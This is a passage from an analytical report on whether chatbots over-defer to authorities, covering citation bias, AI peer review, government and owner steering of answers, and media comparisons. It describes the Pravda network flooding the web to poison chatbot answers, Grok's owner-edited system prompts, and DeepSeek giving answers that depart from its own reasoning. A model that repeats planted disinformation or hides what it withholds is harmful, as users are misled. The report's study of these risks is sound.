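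Human authors who criticized earlier work tended to choose recent papers with few citations. The models' critical sentences cited papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older. An author who lets a model draft the survey of earlier work may therefore leave out the field's current disputes. Giving GPT-5.1 access to web search restored almost none of the missing criticism.

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer famous papers because of their prestige or because the papers are better. For each of 250 computer science questions, eight models chose the best of ten papers after seeing their abstracts, authors, places of publication and citation counts. The most prestigious papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations. The researchers then swapped the prestige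 details between high-ranking and low-ranking papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The share of recommendations going to the originally top-ranking papers fell to 32.5%, and the share going to the originally lowest-ranking papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2%.

This is good evidence that prestige itself influences the models. Jinadu and colleagues' main figure, that the swap changed 39.2% of individual recommendations, is harder to interpret, because some of those recommendations would probably have changed if the researchers had asked again. Instructions to ignore prestige worked better on the models' explanations than on their choices. The strongest instruction reduced the share of explanations that mentioned prestige from 31.6% to 7.6%, but the swap still changed 31.4% of recommendations, compared with 44.2% without any such instruction.

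Models cite papers unevenly even when the prestige details are hidden. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, took 120 papers on one machine-learning topic, invented new authors for them and removed their citation counts. They showed eleven models random sets of 30 papers and let them cite at most ten from each set. Each model gave between 23% and 30% of its citations to the twelve papers it cited most, compared with the 15.6% expected from random choice. Each model also left between two and 20 papers uncited, although each paper appeared about 30 times.

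The eleven models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and they largely favoured the same papers. Even the best mixture of models left 55% of the excess concentration, so a researcher whose paper one model overlooks can't count on another company's model to find it. Eight specialists who did part of the same task spread their choices almost as evenly as random selection would. This comparison is weak because one person handled 41 of the 53 sets, and because choices that look random may reflect careless reading as easily as open-mindedness.

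These experiments don't show whether the neglected papers disagreed with the rest of their field. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) comes closer. It reports that models favored papers that developed existing work over papers that were highly disruptive. But a disruptive paper isn't necessarily a dissenting one, since a new laboratory technique can transform a field without contradicting anyone.

### What scientists cite after they adopt AI

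The best evidence against the critics comes from scientists' reference lists. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. They looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts and compared each author's references before and after those signs first appeared. Relative to similar authors who hadn't adopted AI, adopters began citing documents that were on average 0.38 years newer and had about 2% fewer citations, which gives no sign of a shift toward famous work. Adopters were also 11.9% more likely to cite books.

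Reading habits changed in the same direction. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023, people who reached preprints through Bing began opening newer and less-cited ones, compared with people who came from Google. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) likewise found that papers written with AI cited more references, on a wider range of topics, though it warns that some of the extra references may be only weakly relevant.

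The changes that Kusumegi and colleagues found are small, and their data end in June 2024. An abstract can show that someone wrote with AI, but not that they searched with it. Scientists also chose whether to adopt AI, so those who did may already have been changing how they worked.

Papers by authors who don't check what a model gives them show the opposite pattern. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references and estimated that nearly 147,000 references in 2025 were to papers that don't exist. Real scientists named in the invented references had 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also leaned toward prominent scientists. One explanation for both patterns is that AI broadens the reading of researchers who use it to search and then judge the results themselves,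 but narrows the reading of those who accept its list.

### Choosing what to study

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* that AI could narrow science even if it stopped making factual mistakes. They explained why in Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*. In a "monoculture of knowing", scientists shift toward questions that AI tools can answer, because they can publish papers on those questions faster. In a "monoculture of the knower", AI takes the place of people with different backgrounds and training, leaving a group that thinks alike and is less likely to spot a false assumption.

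Messeri and Crockett also think scientists may not notice the narrowing. Researchers may mistake the questions that suit AI for the only ones worth asking, or assume that a tool is neutral when it reflects its developers' views. These are predictions, and most of the uses of AI that Messeri and Crockett discuss were still proposals or early trials in 2024.

A 2026 *Nature* paper by Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, measured something close to the first kind of monoculture. It examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Among junior scientists who went on to lead research projects, those who used AI did so 1.37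 years sooner.

The researchers used software to map papers so that those on similar subjects sat close together, then measured the range of topics in a batch by how far its papers spread out. Batches of AI papers were 4.63% less spread out than batches of other papers. The narrowing appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular problem without building on each other's work.

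The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers and doesn't show that science as a whole has shrunk by that much. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, and if AI let scientists write those papers on top of their other work, their fields may cover as much ground as before. The figure is more worrying as a forecast of what could happen if most scientists adopt the same tools. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which followed several disciplines over a decade, found that research was still following established trends.

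The result also has little to do with deference, because most of the AI in these papers was older software that finds patterns in data and doesn't repeat anyone's opinions. Hao and colleagues found that AI research clusters where data are plentiful, and that a topic's funding priority and earlier impact made almost no difference. Their results for the chatbot era look similar but are preliminary.

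A dissenter could still suffer indirectly. Researchers tend to collect little data on questions they consider settled, so AI may be less useful to someone who wants to reopen one. That person must compete for jobs with colleagues who use AI and publish much more, though their higher output may be partly because productive scientists are more likely to adopt AI. Teams that used AI also had fewer junior members on average (1.99, compared with 2.89 in other teams). A field with fewer trainees may have fewer people who, like Marshall, haven't yet absorbed its assumptions.

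### Journal and grant review

Reviewers judge whether a claim is plausible, and a model trained on the accepted view may treat a departure from it as a mistake. AI already influences reviews. In a 2025 randomized trial at a large machine-learning conference, 27% of reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews, according to *Prestige over merit* (2025).

AI reviewers so far seem no harsher on novel papers than human reviewers are. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) compared reviewers' scores with measures of how novel, conventional and disruptive each paper was. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on. Both human and AI reviewers tended to score more disruptive papers lower. Human scores fell slightly as novelty rose, with a correlation of −0.10, while most models' scores rose slightly, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.10.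 The models also slightly favoured conventional papers, which the human reviewers slightly marked down. All these relationships are weak, since a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variation in scores.

AI reviewers also differ a lot from one another. In *PRISM* (2026), the reviewing program SEA described the contribution as novel in 83% of its claims about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers and 41% for another program, DeepReview. Which program a journal uses could therefore matter more to an unorthodox author than whether it uses AI at all.

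Dissenters face a larger danger if many journals use the same AI reviewer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. A single AI reviewer was still useful, because about a quarter of its criticisms were unlike any the human reviewers had raised.

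Dissenters benefit from disagreement among reviewers because a rejected author can try another journal. Suppose a paper has a 30% chance of persuading any one reviewer, and the author submits it to five journals with one reviewer each. If the reviewers judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts the paper is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five journals use the same AI program and it always gives the same verdict, the chance stays at 30%. Real programs' verdicts vary somewhat from run to run. Uniform verdicts would also help journals reject bad papers that currently get published after enough attempts.

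*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that models gave higher ratings than human reviewers did, especially to papers the humans had rated as middling or poor. Higher ratings don't help a dissenter if everyone gets them and the journal still accepts the same number of papers. A study of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, summarized in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), found that fully AI-written reviews used a narrower range of scores and were worse at separating good papers from bad ones. An editor who can't rely on the scores may turn to the authors' reputations instead.

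AI reviewers may also respond to things unrelated to a paper's argument. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), GPT-5.5 gave AI-written papers an average score of 5.77, compared with 5.44 for matched human-written papers. People then judged the 15 pairs in which AI reviewers had most favoured the AI-written paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. The AI reviewers were most likely to have gone wrong on these pairs, so the check exaggerates how often people would disagree with them overall. The study of 125,000 pairs attributes a similar preference for AI-written papers to real differences in quality.

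Human reviewers penalize dissent too. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney asked 75 journal reviewers to assess papers with identical methods but different results. They rated papers much lower when the results contradicted their own theoretical views. Repeating this experiment with AI and human reviewers would show whether AI makes the penalty larger or smaller. The studies of novelty can't show this, because a paper can be novel and still confirm what specialists already believe.

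All these experiments concern papers rather than grant applications, where a bias against dissent would probably do more harm. An author whose paper is rejected can post it online, but a researcher who doesn't get funding may never run the experiment. Grant reviewers also have no results to look at, so they rely more on what the field already considers plausible.

### Describing dissenters to the public

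When a dispute reaches the public, people may ask a chatbot who a dissenting scientist is and whether to take them seriously. Critics may have written much of the text about a dissenter, and a chatbot that summarizes it could repeat their verdict and leave out the evidence. It could also give a dissenter too much credit. For example, a chatbot would mislead a patient if it called Peter Duesberg a distinguished molecular biologist with doubts about HIV and didn't add that specialists overwhelmingly reject those doubts.

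The evidence on this stage is indirect. Jinadu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models asked to name leading physicists favoured senior, highly cited ones. A journalist who asks a chatbot whom to interview may therefore get mostly the names of established scientists. The softened criticism that Liu and colleagues found could also keep readers from learning that a dispute exists. Gürdal and Torul found that most models stayed confident on questions that divided economists, so a chatbot might describe a member of a large minority as an eccentric.

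In a direct test, researchers could ask chatbots to describe the views and standing of living scientists who hold minority positions, including some positions with substantial support among specialists and some with almost none. Specialists on both sides would then mark the errors. The test should also include orthodox scientists of similar rank for comparison, since chatbots make mistakes about people whom nobody disputes too.

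### Help for outsiders

AI also gives dissenters some of the help that established scientists get from colleagues. A researcher without a laboratory or a well-stocked library can use it to find papers, choose a statistical test, draft an article in good English and prepare for reviewers' likely objections. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders tended to stay out of a subfield while its star scientist was alive. Easier access to a field's knowledge could encourage more of them to enter.

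AI may help most with literature search. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) tested a tool that reads a whole paper and then follows chains of references. The tool found about ten times the share of relevant literature that an ordinary keyword search found. An AI judge rated 51% of human authors' references at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of those in the best automated selections. The judge may have been biased toward the kinds of references the tools select, but the result is a reason not to treat every departure from human citation habits as a fault.

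One of those habits is citing friends. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, between 7% and 10% of human citations went to the authors' own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% of the models' citations. A dissenter with few allies in a field gains if authors choose references without regard to whom they know.

AI also helps people who write in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more preprints after adopting AI, depending on the archive. For scientists with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase was 24% to 46%. These scientists aren't necessarily dissenters, but a language barrier can keep a sound objection from being heard.

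The same help is available to people with bad ideas, which may take away part of the benefit. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among those written with it, so polished writing has become a poor sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors facing more papers may fall back on the authors' reputations and institutions. An unknown researcher with a correct but unpopular result could then write a better paper than before yet have more trouble getting anyone to read it.

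## Can governments or owners steer AI answers by choosing the authorities?

A chatbot that defers to official bodies lets someone else decide whose claims deserve its users' attention. If it repeats what a health agency publishes, whoever runs the agency can change the chatbot's answers without access to the model, and so can whoever decides which agencies it should trust. Chatbots' owners and the governments that license them have clearly changed what chatbots tell people, but there is much less evidence on whether a government can do this just by rewriting an official page.

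### An early warning

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) described this danger in *Truthful AI*, a year before ChatGPT came out. They wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. They proposed that some institutions certify systems and others rule on challenged statements, but they also described how political interests might take control of such institutions. For example, a government could appoint sympathetic judges, human or AI, to rule on a politicized subject. The slant could last for a long time if later judges treated those rulings as precedents or relied on AI systems that the institution had already approved as truthful.

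To prevent this, Evans and colleagues suggest basing rulings on outside evidence rather than precedent, so that new evidence can overturn them. They would also let an AI system express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, such as a warning that the official judges would probably call the statement false. They see banning an opinion regardless of caveats as a sign that a standard is going wrong.

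The proposed body would work somewhat like a court. In practice, developers make most of these decisions themselves when they choose which websites a search favours or which sources graders should check answers against. Developers don't have to hear appeals, and most users never find out about these choices.

### Rewriting a trusted page

The CDC's website used to state that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025 the agency changed the page to say that this statement is not evidence-based, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*. Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) reports that a large body of high-quality research contradicts the claim that vaccines cause autism, and that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long promoted it. Kennedy told the agency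 to change the wording, according to a USA Today report cited by i-Base, a British HIV information charity. Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* quotes a spokesman for Kennedy's department as saying the change reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

The new text adds that studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. No set of studies could rule out every possible effect of every vaccine, so the claim is hard to refute as written. But it misleads readers, who will take it to mean that the evidence is evenly balanced.

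The page also kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. According to POZ, an American magazine about HIV, a note explains that the heading stayed only "due to an agreement" with Senator Bill Cassidy, and the rest of the page contradicts the heading. A chatbot that retrieved the page could cite the CDC for either answer, depending on which passage it selected.

This case fits the capture argument closely because officials changed a trusted source without changing any AI model. But nobody appears to have published a systematic test of how chatbots answered before and after the change. Wichita Liberty's blog post *Updated*, written with research help from Anthropic's Claude, concluded that the old text was accurate and the new text contradicted decades of research. This is a single anecdote, and the blogger may have influenced the result.

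Most chatbots would probably resist the change. A model that answers from memory has learned from a huge amount of text that denies a link, and one rewritten page barely changes the balance. This inertia is useful here, though it would also make a model slow to accept a real discovery. Chatbots that search the web are more vulnerable, because the CDC's page may appear at the top of the results within days, but the search will probably also find medical societies and foreign agencies that disagree.

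A chatbot could do harm without endorsing the claim that vaccines cause autism. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism, and that most people are uncertain about such claims rather than convinced. If chatbots stopped denying a link and called the question unsettled, some undecided parents might delay a vaccination.

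### Conditions on government purchases

A government can also try to steer AI answers through what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order on which language models federal agencies may buy. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's reasoning that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but is obliged not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas.

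The order sets two requirements, which the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned into instructions for agencies that December:

- **Truth-seeking** means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
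- **Ideological neutrality** means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma, using the words "such as DEI" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The budget office's definition omits those words. Its memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

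Supporters of the order can point to evidence that chatbots lean one way. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and it never gave only right-leaning arguments. This tally can't separate bias from accuracy where one party's position is closer to the evidence. But where the answer depends on values, a citizen of either party has reason to object if a government's chatbot always argues for the other side.

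Critics object to letting the government judge AI answers. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows this concern most clearly. If the government notifies a contractor of repeated inaccurate or misleading answers, the contractor must correct them at its own expense, possibly by retraining the model. The contractor must also test for bias using government-approved questions. If it fails to fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment.

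Any administration could use the clause. Officials who believed the CDC's new page could fault a model for not acknowledging uncertainty about vaccines and autism, while officials with the opposite politics could call a conservative argument misleading and demand its removal. The clause also forbids a model to favour or disfavour any "viewpoint" by default, which conflicts with truth-seeking whenever one viewpoint is false.

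The rules have since become milder. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, first made the requirements stricter between its March and June 2026 drafts, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. A trade group for large software companies replied that the standards were vague and that perfect accuracy is impossible for models that produce answers by probability. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause drops most of the language about unbiased AI and asks only for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to stop using them at any time.

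The final clause mostly drew relief. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who saw less opportunity for "political weaponization" but thought an official could still try to coerce a company. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A day later the Pentagon issued its own contract templates, which still use the order's principles.

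There appears to be no documented case of a company changing a factual answer because of the order. A company can also give agencies a separately configured version of its chatbot and leave the public one unchanged. Companies do face pressure, though. Trump at one point told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company "woke", although that dispute was about limits on military use, not the content of answers.

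### Content rules in China

An American company that dislikes the purchase conditions can give up the contract and still sell to the public. A company in China doesn't have this choice, because China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. They require these services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures also require providers to make answers more accurate, and on most subjects this doesn't conflict with the other requirements.

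Researchers distinguish hard censorship, where a model refuses to answer, from soft censorship, where it answers but omits or plays down important facts. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, found few refusals but a good deal of soft censorship. The model replaced critical material with official framing. Its final answers to sensitive questions often departed from the reasoning it had written beforehand, especially when a question mentioned the Chinese government or calls for people to mobilize. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift in models that interpret images.

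Soft censorship, in which a chatbot gives a fluent official account instead of refusing to answer, does more to entrench a false belief because the user has no warning that anything is being withheld. Someone who gets a refusal knows this and can look elsewhere.

These rules can also affect users abroad. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek's R1 model censored political answers in several languages, and other models trained on its output also censored answers. A developer in another country who builds on such a model may adopt a Chinese content rule without knowing it.

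In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Models from every region, not only China, refused to answer or left out information, mostly in ways tailored to the company's home audience. The study counts any refusal or omission as censorship, including those that come from a company's own caution, so the result doesn't show that Western governments ordered any of it.

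### An owner's instructions

A company can steer its chatbot more directly than any government can. Most chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation. The company can edit this prompt to change the answers immediately, without retraining the model.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has several times changed what this prompt told its chatbot Grok about sources. In February 2025 it told Grok to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), the xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company withdrew the instruction after users noticed it. By May, the prompt told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", as a report from The Verge reproduced by techyes shows. That month someone also changed the prompt so that Grok took seriously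 the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In July, a new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, as a later report in Fortune (2025) describes.

These changes show that an owner can choose a chatbot's authorities with a one-sentence instruction, but they don't show how much each instruction changed its answers to ordinary factual questions. Users complained of conservative answers after the July change, but this evidence is anecdotal. Columbia Journalism Review describes an earlier Reuters Institute check in which Grok-2, asked about German elections, overwhelmingly cited official websites and mainstream, nonpartisan media. The check predates the May and July instructions, so it can't measure their effect, but it suggests that models rely on established sources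 unless told otherwise.

Grok is the best-documented case partly because xAI publishes its prompts. The Verge found that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies to do so. Other companies also decide which sources their chatbots trust, but it is harder for outsiders to find out how.

### Flooding the web with text for models

Someone who controls neither an institution nor a model can still publish large amounts of text in the hope that chatbots will draw on it. The best-known example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the nonprofit American Sunlight Project thought the network was aimed more at chatbots than at human readers.

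Two studies reached very different conclusions about whether this works. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story 33.55% of the time, debunked it 48.22% of the time and gave no real answer 18.22% of the time, according to infoDOCKET (2025). For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), working from Manchester and Bern, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked stories. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025).

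The difference probably comes from the questions the studies used. NewsGuard's standard method includes prompts that assume the false story is true and prompts from a user who wants help spreading it, so its figure reflects a stress test more than an ordinary user's experience. NewsGuard also chose stories that the network was already promoting. Both studies are small and tested chatbots that developers have since replaced.

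Alyukov and colleagues argue that most of the Kremlin-linked citations they found came from data voids, subjects with few reliable search results. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, warns that hostile states may target these gaps. Lawfare describes how an invented story can fill one after many fringe websites repeat it. A false claim about an obscure Ukrainian official could get into a chatbot's answers this way much more easily than one about vaccines, which thousands of reliable pages cover.

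Deference to established institutions is a good defence against attempts to sway a model by flooding the web with new sites, because the model gives those sites little weight. But the more weight it gives the institutions, the more a government or owner can gain by controlling one.

### Spreading trust over many institutions

A developer can reduce this danger by having its model compare answers from institutions that different people control. Suppose there is a 10% chance that political pressure will make a given health agency publish a particular falsehood. A chatbot that follows only that agency has a 10% chance of repeating it. A chatbot that follows the majority of five such agencies would repeat it only if at least three of them published it, and the chance of that is less than 1% if pressure on each agency is unrelated to pressure on the others.

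However, the chance that at least one of the five gives way is 41%. Evans and colleagues point out that having several truth-judging bodies makes it harder for one actor to control what counts as true, but more likely that somebody captures one of them. Five agencies therefore protect users only if the chatbot compares them instead of citing whichever one the search ranks first. Evans and colleagues also suggest decentralized bodies modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets, whose many scattered contributors are hard to control.

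The agencies must also be independent of one another. The CDC and the NIH answer to the same health secretary, so their agreement adds little protection against pressure from above. Even international agreement doesn't rule out honest error, since the WHO and other agencies all played down the airborne spread of COVID-19 in early 2020.

Checking the underlying studies offers further protection. For example, American officials cannot rewrite a 2019 study that followed 657,461 Danish children and found no higher risk of autism in those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. But governments influence which studies get done. i-Base reports that the United States has cancelled thousands of research projects, and that its science budgets are far larger than those of any European country. Cancelling research changes the evidence much more slowly than editing a web page does, but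 the damage is harder to undo.

### When a model defers to no institution

Building a model that defers to no institution and reasons from the evidence is one response to institutional capture, but it shifts influence over users from bodies such as the CDC to the model's developer. The developer still has to train the model, choose its data and decide which of its conclusions to reward.

In July 2025 xAI found that Grok, when asked for its opinion, sometimes looked up what Musk or the company had said in order to match its answer to theirs. The programmer Willison documents that xAI then added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. As Grok's owner, xAI can also remove that instruction.

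Outsiders can at least check what a named institution says. Journalists noticed the CDC's new wording almost at once because they could compare the public page with its earlier version. A change in how a company grades answers during post-training leaves no public record to compare.

### What elected governments may decide

"Capture" is a loaded word for what may simply be an elected government changing its policy. Voters choose governments partly to decide which health risks are acceptable and what public money should pay for. Britain began offering all young children a chickenpox vaccine only in 2026, about three decades after the United States did, although officials in both countries had access to the same studies. A company that taught its chatbot to ignore one country's official advice because its staff preferred another's would be overruling voters without a mandate.

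A government has authority over its recommendations but not over what causes a disease. A parent who asks which vaccines the CDC recommends should get the CDC's current list, even if many paediatricians dislike it. If the parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, the answer depends on studies, which an election doesn't change. Mbeki's government had a democratic mandate to set South Africa's health budget, but that mandate was not evidence about whether HIV causes AIDS.

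Many questions involve both facts and value judgments. The answer to "Is this vaccine safe?" depends on how often the vaccine causes harm and how much harm is acceptable. A chatbot can separate the two by giving the measured risk, saying what the user's government advises, and noting where that advice differs from expert consensus. Officials would still control the part of the answer that reports their policy, but to change the rest they would have to persuade researchers in other countries as well as their own.

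## Is AI deference worse than search engines, broadcasting or social media?

Owners and governments can also influence newspapers, broadcasters and search engines, all of which sometimes repeat experts' mistakes. Defenders of chatbots therefore ask what people would use instead. For the general public, chatbots compare well with social media and 1960s television news, but less well with search engines, which show readers more of the disagreement. Hardly any of the evidence concerns researchers, whose deference could do the most to entrench an error.

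### What people would consult instead

If parents stopped asking chatbots about vaccines, many would ask friends, watch videos or turn to websites that share their politics. They would be unlikely to start reading immunology journals. The philosopher Dan Williams makes this comparison in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, which *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes at length. He argues that social media shifted influence from experts to popular opinion, including "xenophobia, conspiracy theories, and quack science", and that language models are a "technocratising" force that shifts it back.

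Social media companies earn money from whatever holds people's attention, but AI companies want to sell expert-level help, which gives them a commercial reason to be accurate. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) adds that law firms won't pay for a model that gets case law wrong. Chatbots are also more polite and patient than many experts. They address a person's particular doubts for as long as the person likes, usually in private, so the person can change their mind without losing face.

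The economics blogger Noah Smith makes a similar case in an article republished by Asia Times, citing a 2026 study by Renault and colleagues. They collected 1,671,841 requests from X users asking Grok or Perplexity, another chatbot, to check a claim. On posts that both chatbots rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time and flatly contradicted each other 13.6% of the time. On a small sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, the chatbots' checks improved people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do, which is a good result for checks that take seconds.

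These benefits go to people who ask AI questions, but AI also affects what many others see as they scroll through social media. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* that models editing posts on contested topics consistently changed the posts' direction, even when explicitly told to preserve the meaning.

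Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and bases it mostly on personal use of chatbots, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. Another Hvylya article quotes Williams conceding to critics that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that language models "might reduce epistemic diversity in broader society". Williams likens chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, in which experts would gather facts and explain them to the public. Lippmann trusted experts too much, and Williams accepts that chatbots don't remove this problem.

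The comparison with rumour is a strong reply to the view that patients would be better off without chatbots, but it is weak when applied to researchers. A graduate student choosing a topic would otherwise read papers and argue with a supervisor, which may be better than asking a chatbot. Chatbots may also damage good alternatives. Vox points out that they are taking revenue from news organizations, which will then produce less of the reporting that chatbots rely on.

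### Do chatbots draw people together?

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes media that make people's views of the world more alike from media that make them less alike. Matthews puts the printing press in the second group. It let sixteenth-century readers compare texts that a twelfth-century monk could never have seen side by side, and they noticed the contradictions. Matthews thinks social media also makes people's views diverge, while chatbots make them converge, because a chatbot behaves in much the same way for everyone until a user gives it context.

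John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to measure this in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, which appeared on 28 March 2026. The analysis used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). A critical article in UnHerd (2026) describes the method:

1. Burn-Murdoch had language models play ordinary users, and gave half of these simulated users political opinions taken from the survey.
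2. The simulated users discussed political subjects with the leading chatbots.
3. Burn-Murdoch calculated each simulated user's new opinion as 80% of the original one plus 20% of the chatbot's.

According to passages quoted in From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), all the chatbots moved users away from the extremes. Grok pulled them toward the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek toward the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, beliefs that are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

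The size of the movement comes from the third step. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 10, a chatbot takes position 6 with everyone, and each user moves 20% of the way toward it. A user at 10 moves to 9.2 and a user at 0 moves to 1.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. It would also shrink to 8 if the chatbot took any other fixed position. If the chatbot instead flattered both users, taking position 9 with the first and 1 with the second, the gap would still shrink, to 9.6. The simulation can therefore show where chatbots stand and how much they adjust to the user, but not how far real people move. UnHerd adds that the study Burn-Murdoch cites for the 20% figure tested models that were instructed to persuade, and did not find a general shift of that size.

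From Arse to Elbow, a British political blog, objects that the survey was designed to distinguish Democrats from Republicans, so its far-left position is roughly Barack Obama's. Moving someone away from that "extreme" is less impressive than it sounds.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is better evidence, because real people's opinions converged in it despite the chatbot's flattery. But Smith concedes that people could converge on something false. Changing opinions may also be harder than either side assumes. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, since most people follow little political news and lasting changes in public opinion are hard to achieve. A survey before the 2026 Scottish election, reported in Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, found that chatbots were only an emerging source of election information,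 though many younger voters already used them.

### Television, search engines and chatbots compared

People relied on a few sources long before AI. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the American televisions in use at the dinner hour were showing one of three network newscasts, according to a history of television news that Matthews quotes. By the mid-1970s the share had fallen to 75%. The networks relied heavily on official sources and treated opinions outside a narrow range as suspect. In 1961 CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, a broadcaster could express the same views without trouble.

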